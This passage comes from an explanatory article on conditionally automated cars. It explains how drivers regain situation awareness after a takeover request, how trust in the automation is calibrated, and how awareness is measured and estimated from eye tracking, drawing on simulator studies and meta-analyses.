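# Using predicted driver awareness to support takeover and calibrate trust in automated vehicles

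## Conditional automation, situation awareness and trust

Some cars can drive themselves on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat does something else, provided that person takes over when the car signals. Engineers working on such cars try to estimate what the driver is aware of on the road and how much she trusts the automation. They use these estimates to decide when to warn her, what to show on the dashboard and how the car should drive.

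A car is driving itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while its driver reads a book. Ahead, cones close her lane and divert traffic into the next one. The automation cannot handle the altered road, so it alerts her with a tone and a dashboard message. She now has to put the book down, work out what is happening around her and steer into a gap between other vehicles, while the car covers 33 metres every second. If she does nothing, the car will brake to a stop, perhaps in a lane that other vehicles are using.

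Roadworks are a common example in this field. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) lists them first among its examples of unplanned events in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), its rules for approving such motorway systems. They also appear in the simulator experiments in *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou, 2024) and *Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Suchan and Osterloh, 2023).

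### Who has to watch the road

The usual terms come from SAE, an engineers' association that writes standards for the car industry. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). The distinction between Level 2 and Level 3 determines whether a driver can read a book while the system drives.

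In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and step in, unprompted, whenever the car makes a mistake. In conditional automation (Level 3), the car also watches the road under set conditions, for example on a motorway with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, explains that the driver then has no duty to monitor the road or the system but must stay available to resume driving. The driver reading at the roadworks is therefore doing nothing wrong if a Level 3 feature is engaged, though reading would be dangerous with a Level 2 feature.

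The automation level describes the feature in use, and one car may offer features at several levels. A driver can therefore go from Level 3 to Level 2 during a drive, and Avetisyan and colleagues list confusion about the current mode among the hazards of conditional automation. SAE also defines each role by what the design expects of the driver, regardless of what she does, so a driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still responsible for watching it.

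At Level 4, the car no longer depends on the driver to resume control. The boundary with Level 3 is not entirely sharp, because a Level 3 car may also be able to stop itself. SAE's 2021 revision allowed for some automated fallback at Level 3, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

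### Request, time budget and fallback

A takeover request is the car's signal that the driver must resume driving. The time budget is the time between that signal and the moment the driver must be in control. If the driver does not take over, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop.

The time budget depends first on whether the car could have predicted the event. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit on the route, UNECE requires the car to request a takeover early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts the stopping manoeuvre, barring a severe failure, and should then brake at no more than 4 m/s². A car that holds 120 km/h until it starts braking travels 333 metres in those ten seconds and needs another 139 metres to stop, so the request has to come nearly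 half a kilometre before the exit.

Such planning is impossible for roadworks missing from the map, because the car can send the request only when its sensors detect them. If it detects them 200 metres away, it will reach the cones in six seconds at constant speed, so it has to slow down to give the driver longer. The stop also carries some risk. The car switches on its hazard lights and heads for the safest place it can reach, but that may be its own lane.

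Avetisyan and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator seven seconds to take over at 35 mph (56 km/h) before the car made an emergency stop. Suchan and Osterloh conclude from earlier handover studies that a driver needs at least seven to ten seconds to take over safely. The time available is therefore about the same as the time needed, so a design that gives every driver the same warning leaves little margin for a driver who is absorbed in a book.

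### What the driver has to know

She must recover situation awareness in those seconds. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley defined it in three parts: perception (noticing what is around), comprehension (understanding what it means) and projection (predicting what it will do next). These parts are also called Levels 1, 2 and 3, but the names perception, comprehension and projection avoid confusion with SAE's unrelated levels of automation.

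At the roadworks, perception means that the driver looks up and sees the cones, a sign with a lower speed limit, a lorry ahead in the next lane and a van in her mirror. Comprehension means that she understands that her lane is about to end, that the new limit applies to her, and that she has to move into the gap between the lorry and the van. Projection means that she predicts what will happen in the next few seconds. The van is gaining on the lorry, so the gap will have closed by the time she reaches the cones, and she should slow down and merge behind the van.

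Each part builds on the one before, and a driver can succeed at one but fail at the next. She may see the van without registering how fast it is coming. According to Suchan and Osterloh, perception depends on attention, which goals and expectations guide. Workload and stress affect comprehension, while projection relies mainly on experience and training. A sudden takeover makes all three harder. A driver who was trying to finish a chapter a moment ago must now quickly interpret an unfamiliar road layout.

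An eye-tracking camera comes closest to measuring a driver's perception, but it records only where she looked. Software has to infer what she understood and what she expects. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers partial automation, states that the monitoring systems it requires can detect physical signs that a driver has disengaged but cannot directly assess whether her mind is elsewhere.

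Awareness is only one part of takeover readiness, the ability to resume driving safely in the time available. A driver who fully understands the scene but has a laptop blocking the steering wheel is not ready to take over.

### Trust, and how it differs from reliance

Whether the driver was reading depends partly on her trust in the car. Most later work on automated cars adopts the definition in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A driver on the motorway faces both, because she cannot be certain that the car will cope with whatever comes next and she may be hurt if it does not.

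Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See separated these with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, such as leaving the automation on, looking away or taking control. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect what people do. A driver may read because she has a meeting soon rather than because she trusts the car, and a driver who trusts the car completely may switch the automation off because she likes driving.

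A car's sensors can register only behaviour, so any attempt to measure trust on the road must infer it from what drivers do. The perspective article *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) cites an experiment by Hergeth and colleagues, which found that drivers' reported trust was strongly related to how often they glanced up to monitor the automation.

Designers should aim for trust calibration, which means matching trust to what the automation can do in the situation at hand, rather than for as much trust as possible. A driver with well-calibrated trust reads on open stretches of road and gets ready to drive when she expects a takeover request, for example because the navigation screen shows roadworks ahead. Overtrust is more trust than the automation's ability warrants. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation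 malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is the opposite error. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

A driver's trust can match her car's ability on average but still be wrong in a particular situation, such as at roadworks. Lee and See therefore add two measures to calibration. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes degrees of capability. If the automation goes from excellent to poor and the driver's trust barely changes, resolution is low. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A driver whose trust is highly specific might trust the car to keep its lane but doubt that it can read temporary road markings, or trust it less in heavy rain than in sunshine. Drivers need this kind of trust for takeovers because the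 automation's ability can drop within a few hundred metres.

The consequences of misplaced trust depend on the level of automation. At Level 2, when a driver trusts the system too much, nobody is reliably watching the road. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that at Levels 4 and 5 the more likely and less serious problem is that people trust the system too little and don't use it. In conditional automation (Level 3), drivers are allowed to look away, so doing so is not evidence of overtrust. They overtrust the system when they behave as though they will never be asked to take over, for instance by going to sleep.

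### A loop that covers both

To help a driver through a takeover, a car has to monitor her, estimate her awareness and trust, and compare those estimates with what the driving situation requires and what the automation can do. It then has to act on any mismatch, observe her response and repeat the process.

Suchan and Osterloh, of the German Aerospace Center, describe a working version of the awareness part, called SituSYS, which their project connected to two driving simulators and a real car. Vehicle sensors record the surroundings while an eye tracker records the driver's gaze. Software calculates which vehicles and signs the driver has probably looked at and adds them to a model of her memory, which includes forgetting. Other modules estimate how she is likely to interpret the scene and what she expects to happen next. SituSYS then compares her modelled understanding with the sensor data,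 ranks the differences by importance and sends the list to the displays, which direct her attention to the most important one.

In the roadworks example, the driver has looked at the cones and the lorry but not in her mirror, so the van would be at the top of the list and a light would come on at that side of the car. If she glanced over, the system would add the van to the modelled memory and remove it from the list. If she didn't, the car could still give stronger warnings and slow down.

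A weakness of the comparison is that SituSYS treats the vehicle's sensor data as the truth, though Suchan and Osterloh acknowledge that sensors make errors. A hazard that the sensors miss cannot appear on the list, and takeovers tend to happen where the automation is near its limits.

SituSYS estimates only the driver's awareness. A design that includes trust must also compare the driver's trust with what the automation can do on the current stretch of road. Besides using warnings and lights, it can change how the vehicle drives. Suchan and Osterloh suggest that the automation could adapt its driving to keep a larger time reserve for a highly distracted driver and a smaller one for an attentive driver.

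Awareness and trust belong in one design because each changes the other. UNECE warns that the better a partial automation system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it to work every time and to supervise it less as the months go by. Avetisyan and colleagues similarly say that drivers who see a system as reliable may be less vigilant, while failures and surprises can sharpen their attention. However, Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do. The scale measured a general disposition, not trust in one machine at one moment. Even so, the result is reason enough not to assume that a trusting driver is unaware,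 so the car has to estimate both trust and awareness.

What the driver sees of the car's performance in turn affects her trust. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes this as a feedback cycle and illustrates it with a road study by Beggiato and colleagues. Fifteen drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off by the fifth. Drivers tend to forget limitations of the system that they have read about but never met on the road. The article concludes that the range of situations a driver has experienced matters more than the distance she has driven. Reading interferes with this learning because the driver does not see how the car handles a merging lorry or a faded lane marking, so takeovers make up a disproportionate share of what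 she sees.

Any action meant to change the driver's situation awareness can therefore disturb her trust, and vice versa. If she has already seen the van, a warning about it gives her no new information, and after several such warnings she may discount the next one. A display that shows every cone the car has detected may improve her awareness when she looks at it, but it may also convince her that the car can handle the roadworks, so that she goes back to her book.

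## How awareness returns after a takeover request, and how it is measured

When a tone signals a takeover request, a driver who has been reading on the motorway looks up, puts her hands on the wheel and begins to steer or brake. Her understanding of the traffic returns over the same seconds, but more slowly. Cameras and sensors can time her movements, but researchers have to test her to find out what she has understood, and every test they use has a known flaw.

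### From the first glance to stable driving

Gold and colleagues timed the early steps in a driving simulator, where drivers had either five or seven seconds before they would hit a stationary object. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) reports that drivers, on average, looked away from their non-driving task after 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked the mirrors after about 3 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that the average first control input came after 2.1 seconds with the five-second budget and 2.9 seconds with the seven-second budget. On average, then, drivers began to steer or brake before they checked their mirrors, or at about the same time. At the roadworks, a driver might start moving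 into the next lane without knowing about the van.

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf found a similar gap between readiness to act and understanding. Drivers in their study quickly looked at the road and put their hands on the wheel, but those who had been busy with another task processed the traffic situation less well and strayed further from the centre of the lane.

Some hazards take longer to notice because the driver has to anticipate them. In the simulator study *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel and colleagues returned control to drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared, and compared them with people who had driven manually throughout. Drivers taking back control needed at least eight seconds to detect a latent pedestrian hazard as accurately as the manual drivers did. They may need even longer to stabilise their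 steering and speed fully, with two simulator studies cited by Lu and colleagues suggesting 20 or even 40 seconds.

### Testing what a driver knows

Software that estimates awareness usually learns from examples that pair what the car can record, such as the driver's gaze, with the result of a test of what the driver knew at that moment. If the test wrongly marks a driver as unaware of a van, the software learns the same mistake, and a better camera will not correct it.

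The most widely used test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. The experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens, asks questions such as where the nearest car was or what it was about to do, and compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation. The questions can cover perception, comprehension and projection, and the driver cannot look up the answers. However, she has to answer from memory, and may have known about a nearby van but forgotten it by the time she is asked. SAGAT also measures awareness only at the moments when the experimenter stops the simulation, and it cannot be used on a real motorway because the traffic cannot be paused.

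In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), drivers rate their own awareness, usually after the drive. They rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much they could supply, and how well they understood what was happening. The usual score is understanding plus supply minus demand. SART is inexpensive, doesn't interrupt the drive, and works on real roads, but drivers can't report what they don't know they missed. A driver who merged without incident but never saw a van nearby may give herself a high score.

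The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids most of the memory problem by asking questions while the task continues and the scene remains visible. The experimenter measures how quickly the person answers, assuming that someone who is aware knows the answer or where to find it. However, the questions interfere with what they measure. Asking "Is anyone behind you?" prompts the driver to check the mirror, and answering takes up attention when she has little to spare. A slow answer may mean that she was busy steering, not that she was unaware.

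During the drive, Daze shows the driver short questions on an in-car screen about things she has just passed, such as a vehicle on the hard shoulder, and records her answers and response times. Researchers can use it on real roads, but the driver has to look at the screen and respond, and the researchers need to know what was on the road. Both SPAM and Daze are hard to use in a takeover that lasts only seven seconds.

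Scene rebuilding is a variant of SAGAT that measures the error in metres for each car, which is finer than SAGAT's usual right-or-wrong scoring. Gugerty showed people animated traffic for 18 to 35 seconds, then asked them to mark the positions of the surrounding cars on a view from above. People did worse as the number of cars rose, but in heavier traffic they remembered the most hazardous cars best. The method still depends on memory, and Gugerty later found that people forgot some positions while reporting others. People also have to turn the view through a windscreen into a map, so a poor score may reflect weak spatial skills.

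### How accuracy grows with viewing time

Lu and colleagues at Delft University of Technology used scene rebuilding to measure how awareness grows with time. They showed 34 people 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car travelling at about 100 km/h in the middle lane. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a top-down view of the road and marked whether each was slower than, as fast as or faster than their own car. Two groups saw clips that ended at the same moment but started at different times, so the researchers could compare short and long views of the same final scene.

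Accuracy improved at a different rate for each kind of knowledge. Participants got no better at placing cars in the correct lane after 3 seconds. Errors in the number of cars levelled off at about 7 seconds, and errors in their positions at about 12. Judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. Eye tracking showed that participants divided their glances about equally between the road and the mirrors during the first few seconds, then looked more at the road ahead. They apparently located the cars first and then followed individual ones. Speed judgements may have taken longer to improve because they require watching a car for a while.

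People in the study took about seven seconds to count the cars. The study is often cited as showing that drivers need about that long to regain awareness, but the driver at the roadworks also has to judge how fast the van is closing the gap, which took people longest to judge. The seven-second plateau is also less certain than it appears, because the average error kept falling slightly in longer clips, though the decrease did not pass the researchers' strict significance test.

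At 100 km/h, a car travels 194 metres in 7 seconds and 278 metres in 10. The table combines the results from the clips with the earlier timings. Its rows come from different experiments, so no single group of drivers produced the whole sequence.

| What has happened | Time after the request or start of the clip | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes leave the non-driving task | 0.5 s | 14 m |
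| Hands are on the wheel | 1.5 s | 42 m |
| Driver first steers or brakes | 2.1–2.9 s | 58–81 m |
| Driver checks the mirrors | about 3 s | 83 m |
| Count of nearby cars levels off | about 7 s | 194 m |
| Accuracy of their positions levels off | about 12 s | 333 m |
| Judgement of their speeds is still improving | 20 s | 556 m |
| Driving is fully stable | up to 20 or 40 s | up to 556 or 1,111 m |

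Real drivers may need longer than these participants, who were mostly young men and all came from an engineering university. The participants watched a small screen with full attention, had no other task to put aside first, and saw no cars brake or change lanes. On the other hand, the test counted every car equally, while a driver who has to change lanes can ignore most of them and may know enough to act safely before she could draw an accurate map of the traffic.

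The experiment also gives a reason to doubt self-ratings. Participants rated how difficult each clip was and whether they had enough time. These two ratings correlated with each other, but neither correlated significantly with any measure of accuracy.

### When there is a hazard ahead

The first clips contained no hazards. A hazard might sharpen a driver's awareness by giving the scene a meaning, or take up all of the driver's attention. In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) tested both possibilities with 32 people. In 16 of the 28 clips, the car ahead braked to a standstill, and the clip ended when it was about 20 metres away. Participants first chose whether to swerve left, swerve right, brake or do nothing. They then rated the danger and rebuilt the scene.

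The hazard made little difference to awareness. Participants rated the hazard clips as much more dangerous, and their pupils widened, but they rebuilt those scenes about as accurately as the others, except in the one-second clips, where they placed the cars less accurately if there was a hazard. By the end of the one-second clips with a hazard, only 10% were looking in the rear-view mirror, against 48% when there was no hazard. Lu and colleagues compare this to how witnesses to a crime look at the weapon and miss other details.

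Choosing what to do was harder than seeing that something was wrong. With clips of three to nine seconds, about 95% of decisions were correct when there was no hazard, but only 75–80% when there was one. Longer clips helped little, probably because viewers could tell only near the end which lanes other cars were blocking. The researchers recommend automating such decisions where possible, for example with systems that brake or swerve in an emergency.

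Participants who chose the correct lane did not always place the blocking car on the map afterwards. When a car blocked the left lane and the only way out was to the right, they correctly chose the right lane 90 times and placed a car close by on the left in 69% of those cases. When the right lane was blocked, they correctly chose the left 99 times but placed the blocking car in only 52% of cases. Some may have acted on knowledge that they could not put on the map. Others may have followed a habit of overtaking on the left and been lucky.

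This matters when training an estimator on rebuilt scenes, as researchers have done with the Delft data, because the test could mark a driver as unaware of a car she has just deliberately avoided. But if developers treat every correct manoeuvre as evidence of awareness, they will count drivers who were merely lucky as aware.

The same doubt applies to SAGAT. In 2017, Lu and colleagues cited studies in which SAGAT scores were related to task performance. By 2020, they described those associations as only moderate. In their own experiment, people who made better decisions also tended to judge speeds better, but they were no better at counting or placing the cars.

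### A curve of awareness against time

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving*, turned the results of the first clip experiment into a numerical model. It gives the driver's awareness S at a time t after the takeover request:

S(t) = A × r × (1 − e^(−B × r × t))

Here r is the driver's maximum visual effort divided by the effort the scene requires, and A and B are constants that the researchers fit to data. Awareness starts at zero, rises quickly and then approaches a limit. Because r appears twice, a busier scene both slows the rise and lowers the limit.

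To check the shape of the curve, the researchers used the error in the number of cars that people placed, as a fraction of the true number. They fitted a separate curve for each traffic density:

- four cars: error = 0.018 + 0.261 × e^(−0.82t)
- six cars: error = 0.072 + 0.148 × e^(−0.33t)

The first number in each formula is the error that remains however long the person looks. The second part is the avoidable error, which shrinks with time. With six cars, the total error falls from about 18% after one second to 9% after seven, then levels off at about 7%. With four cars, it falls from 13% to 2% over the same period. Removing nine-tenths of the avoidable error takes viewers 2.8 seconds with four cars and 7.0 seconds with six. Two extra cars more than double the time needed, which is a good reason not to give every driver the same time budget.

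The curves support the model's general shape but not its account of effort, because the researchers did not measure how much effort the viewer made or the scene required. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that a different type of curve might fit just as well. A more serious limitation is that they fitted the model to the count of cars, whereas errors in judging relative speed had not levelled off after 20 seconds. A car that relied on this curve would therefore overestimate how ready its driver was to judge a closing gap.

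### What makes a takeover faster or slower

Takeover time is the time from the request, or from the event that calls for a takeover, to the driver's intervention. Researchers often define the intervention as the first moment the driver turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. Others use a button press or a hand on the wheel, so results from different experiments are not always comparable.

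*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of partial and higher automation, with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but group averages ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, the slowest being for a group that had a 60-second countdown. The paper also compared conditions within the same experiments, which gives a better indication of cause.

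| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Task on a handheld device instead of no handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Predictable request instead of an unexpected one* | −0.54 s |
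| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers with a larger time budget take longer to take over, because they can check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. Takeover time therefore depends on what drivers choose to do as well as on their ability. This may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, since older drivers may react more slowly but choose to respond promptly. The handheld device is more clearly an obstacle, because the driver has to put it down. Her book would presumably delay her in the same way.

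Average takeover times may understate how long drivers need on the road, because practice makes people faster and most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly. A driver who receives her first real request after months of uneventful motorway travel will not have had that practice. Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are most likely to crash. The Irish Times' *Slow 'takeover time' a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show* reports that takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in tests by Eriksson and Stanton. Averages also exclude drivers who never respond, which makes them look better than they should. A car cannot determine from these group figures how long its particular driver will need.

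### Why a fast takeover may be a poor one

Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver resumes control. Researchers measure the hardest braking, the sharpest steering and how far the car strays from the centre of its lane. They also calculate the minimum time to collision, which is the fewest seconds the car was from hitting something at its current speed. Some ask drivers how risky the takeover felt or how satisfied they were with it.

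These measures can conflict with takeover time. A driver who brakes hard one second after the request has a short takeover time, but the car behind may hit her. Another driver has a longer takeover time because she spends three seconds checking the mirrors before merging gently. Urgent situations produce fast responses and harsh manoeuvres, so a short takeover time may only indicate that the driver was in danger. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) also warns that rapid responses can accompany poorer control of steering or speed.

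Measures of takeover quality can also conflict. Hard braking keeps the car further from the cones but rates worse on smoothness. Liang and colleagues identified 38 indicators of takeover outcomes and found no generally accepted standard. The review *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) excluded 21 papers because they contained no objective measure of quality.

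The choice of measure affects what seems to help. Weaver and DeLucia's (2020) *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* covered takeover timing and quality in 51 experiments. They found that non-driving tasks made takeovers worse, especially tasks that used the same resources as driving, such as vision. They found only weak evidence that short time budgets did harm, and giving drivers extra information during the takeover made no measurable difference. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that warnings indicating a hazard's direction did not speed up takeovers, but noted that such warnings might still improve quality.

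Awareness may matter more for some measures of takeover performance than for others. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 simulator takeovers by 57 drivers, each with a seven-second time budget. They measured awareness with eye tracking and questions based on SART, and also measured spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can handle and what the situation demands. They then tested how much adding each one improved predictions of takeover performance based on the driver's age, experience and driving style.

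Awareness was more useful than spare capacity for predicting reflexive responses. It reduced the typical prediction error by about 10% for how soon drivers looked back at the road and 9% for how soon they pressed the button to resume control, while spare capacity did not significantly improve either prediction. For the first deliberate control input, spare capacity reduced the error by 12% and awareness by 6%. Spare capacity also had the greater overall influence on takeover quality, and it reduced the error for perceived risk by 26%, compared with 13% for awareness.

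Part of this pattern may come from the timing of the questionnaire. Drivers rated their awareness, their capacity and the risk after each takeover, when they already knew how it had gone. A driver who had narrowly missed the obstacle would probably report high risk and little spare capacity, however aware she had been when the request came.

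## Estimating awareness from where the driver looks

A car has to estimate its driver's awareness from sensor data, mainly her eye movements, because it cannot pause the traffic to question her. Some estimators give a single score for the whole scene, while others estimate whether the driver has noticed each car, cyclist or pedestrian. At the roadworks, a score of 0.6 out of 1 would suggest that the driver is aware of only some of the traffic, whereas separate estimates for each road user could show that she has not noticed the van.

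Both kinds of estimator use the driver's eye movements. The eyes jump from place to place several times a second. Researchers call the jumps saccades and the pauses between them fixations. People take in almost nothing new during a saccade, so estimators rely mostly on how many fixations there are, how long they last and what they land on.

### Finding the object the driver is looking at

One camera films the driver's face and another films the road. Software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze from the face video, projects it into the road video and identifies the object at that point. Small errors in the estimate matter at motorway distances. At 50 metres, a three-degree error shifts the gaze point by 2.6 metres, which is more than the width of a van.

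*Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) describes a two-camera system with separate modules for estimating gaze, analysing the road scene and matching the two, so developers can replace one module without rebuilding the rest. In *TransGaze-Object*, Sharma, Pande and Chakraborty (2026) combine gaze estimation and matching in a neural network that receives the driver's face together with the vehicles, pedestrians and signs in view, and picks the one the driver is looking at, or the background. They argue that this works better than estimating a gaze point first and then matching it to an object. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) also uses both the face and the road scene, but it estimates the gaze point instead of picking an object.

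The road scene helps correct gaze estimates because drivers look at some things far more often than others. In *MAAD*, Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues added artificial errors to very precise gaze recordings, then had a network correct them using the road video. The network cut the average error from 51.7 pixels to 22.1 when the added errors were largest, but raised it from 15.7 pixels to 18.1 when they were smallest. This kind of correction can overestimate awareness because it moves an uncertain gaze point towards whatever people usually look at. A driver who looked just past a pedestrian may be recorded as having looked at the pedestrian.

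Once the gaze point is known, software still has to identify the object there. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (Deng, Yang and Bian, 2026) compared several methods on 400 street images, taken by day and night, in clear weather and rain. An object detector named 80.8% of the objects correctly and processed 36 images a second. A large vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, named 81.5% correctly. It was much better than the detector at traffic lights (82% against 57%), but it took about 14 seconds per image. A car at 120 km/h travels 467 metres in that time.

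Another method, which outlined the object before classifying it, failed on about four-fifths of the gaze points. If a point fell on a tail light, for example, the software outlined only the tail light, and the classifier could not recognise it as part of a car. All these results are somewhat better than the methods would achieve on real gaze recordings, because annotators chose the points by hand and put every one on an object. Real recordings contain tracking errors and many fixations that fall between objects.

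### Why looking is not the same as noticing

Even a perfect match between gaze and object would only establish what was in front of the driver's eyes, because people can miss things they look at directly. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) reviews the evidence for this. In change blindness, a person misses an obvious change that happens during a blink, a saccade or some other interruption. On the road, movement usually reveals such changes. When experimenters removed that cue, drivers failed to notice changes to traffic signs even after being told to look for them.

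In inattentional blindness, a person misses something in plain view because her attention is on something else, such as a conversation with a passenger. Researchers call the resulting crashes "looked but failed to see". In a typical case, a driver at a T-junction looks towards an approaching motorcycle and then pulls out in front of it. A driver who has just put down a book may make the same error if she is still thinking about the story.

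Drivers also notice things without looking at them. Sharp vision covers a patch only about two degrees across, and more than 95% of the visual field lies outside the central area. Peripheral vision picks up movement and large shapes well enough that, in an experiment by Summala and colleagues, experienced drivers could control the car with it alone. But drivers who had to rely on it were slow to respond when the car ahead braked. Peripheral vision is also poor in cluttered scenes, so a driver may notice a group of pedestrians at the kerb but be unable to tell them apart. People can also shift their attention without moving their eyes, which an eye-tracking camera cannot record.

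Checking that the driver's eyes point at the road ahead is not enough to estimate awareness either. Eisma, Eijssen and de Winter (2022), in *What Attracts the Driver's Eye?*, asked 20 students to supervise an automated car in videos of a motorway drive. The students looked at the left mirror just before the car moved left, and at the speedometer when the road was fairly empty. Extra instructions to monitor the speed or the vehicles alongside also changed where they looked. The paper cites earlier findings that experienced drivers scan more widely and look at the centre of the road less than novices do. A system that rewards only looking straight ahead would therefore penalise good scanning habits.

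Some systems still assume that drivers notice whatever they look at. In *Method for Inferential Continuous Assessment of Driver's Situational Awareness*, Stojmenova Pečečnik, Kofol and Sodnik recorded drivers' gaze in a Level 3 simulator and counted an object as seen whenever the gaze overlapped with it. They judged comprehension and projection from how the person drove. For example, they took braking harder than 2.02 m/s² as a sign that the driver had failed to foresee what was about to happen. Evidence from driving is available only after the driver has taken control, too late to help with the takeover.

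### One score for the whole scene

Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2021), in *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time*, built an estimator from the scenes that viewers rebuilt in the second Delft clip experiment. They report 32 viewers and 33 clips (the abstract swaps the two numbers), for a total of 1,056 examples. Lu and colleagues, who ran the experiment, report 28 clips.

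For each example, Zhou and colleagues calculated an awareness score from the viewer's errors in the number of cars, their positions and their relative speeds. They put each error on a scale from 0 to 1, reversed it so that 1 meant no error, and averaged the three. A viewer could therefore get every speed wrong and still score about 0.67, so a driver with that score could badly misjudge the speed of the van at the roadworks.

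The full version of the estimator used 28 measures, including the length of the clip, the viewer's decision and her rating of how hard the scene was to rebuild. A car could not obtain several of these during a takeover, so the more useful version was one with only 16 measures, all from the eye tracker. These covered the number and length of fixations, where the fixations landed (the road, the sky or one of three mirrors), saccade size and pupil width.

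Zhou and colleagues used boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the viewer looked at the rear-view mirror more than three times, and assigns a value to each group it ends up with. Boosting builds many trees in sequence, each of which corrects the errors that remain after the ones before it. If x stands for a viewer's eye measures, the estimate after tree j is

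ŷ(j) = ŷ(j−1) + f(j)(x)

where f(j)(x) is the correction from the new tree. Once the trees exist, scoring a new example takes less than a thousandth of a second.

Hundreds of trees are hard to read, so Zhou and colleagues explained the results with a method called SHAP. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the eye measures, and the winnings are the gap between one viewer's estimated score and the average estimate. SHAP works out how much the estimate changes when it adds a measure p to a set S of other measures, and takes a weighted average over all such sets:

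φ(p) = Σ [ |S|! × (P − |S| − 1)! / P! ] × [ f(S with p) − f(S) ]

P is the number of measures, |S| is the number in the set, and f is the estimate. In one case from the paper, the viewer's seven fixations on the rear-view mirror added 0.04 to the average estimate of 0.711, and her 26 fixations on the road subtracted 0.02. The other measures brought the estimate to 0.727, close to her actual score of 0.747.

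Across all the examples, the number of fixations on the rear-view mirror had the most influence on the estimate. The estimate rose with more of these fixations, up to about 11, and fell with more fixations on the road. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because a viewer who keeps looking ahead has less time for the mirror. No side-mirror measure was among the nine most useful.

However, SHAP shows how the estimator uses its inputs, not what makes a driver aware. The viewers had to map all the cars around them, including those visible only in the rear-view mirror, so a good map required mirror checks. A driver who needs to read a temporary sign may be better off looking ahead. The mirror count also depends partly on time, because a viewer cannot look at the mirror seven times in a one-second clip. In the full version, clip length was the most important measure. But time cannot be the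 whole explanation, because longer clips also allow more fixations on the road, which lowered the estimate.

### Checking the reported accuracy

With its nine best eye measures, the tree-based estimator had a typical error (root-mean-square error) of 0.121. This was only 4% lower than the 0.126 for linear regression, which multiplies each measure by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The correlation between estimated and actual scores improved much more, from 0.361 with linear regression to 0.719 with the tree-based estimator.

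These figures are hard to reconcile. If an estimator's predictions are sensibly scaled, its correlation r follows from its error and from how much the actual scores vary:

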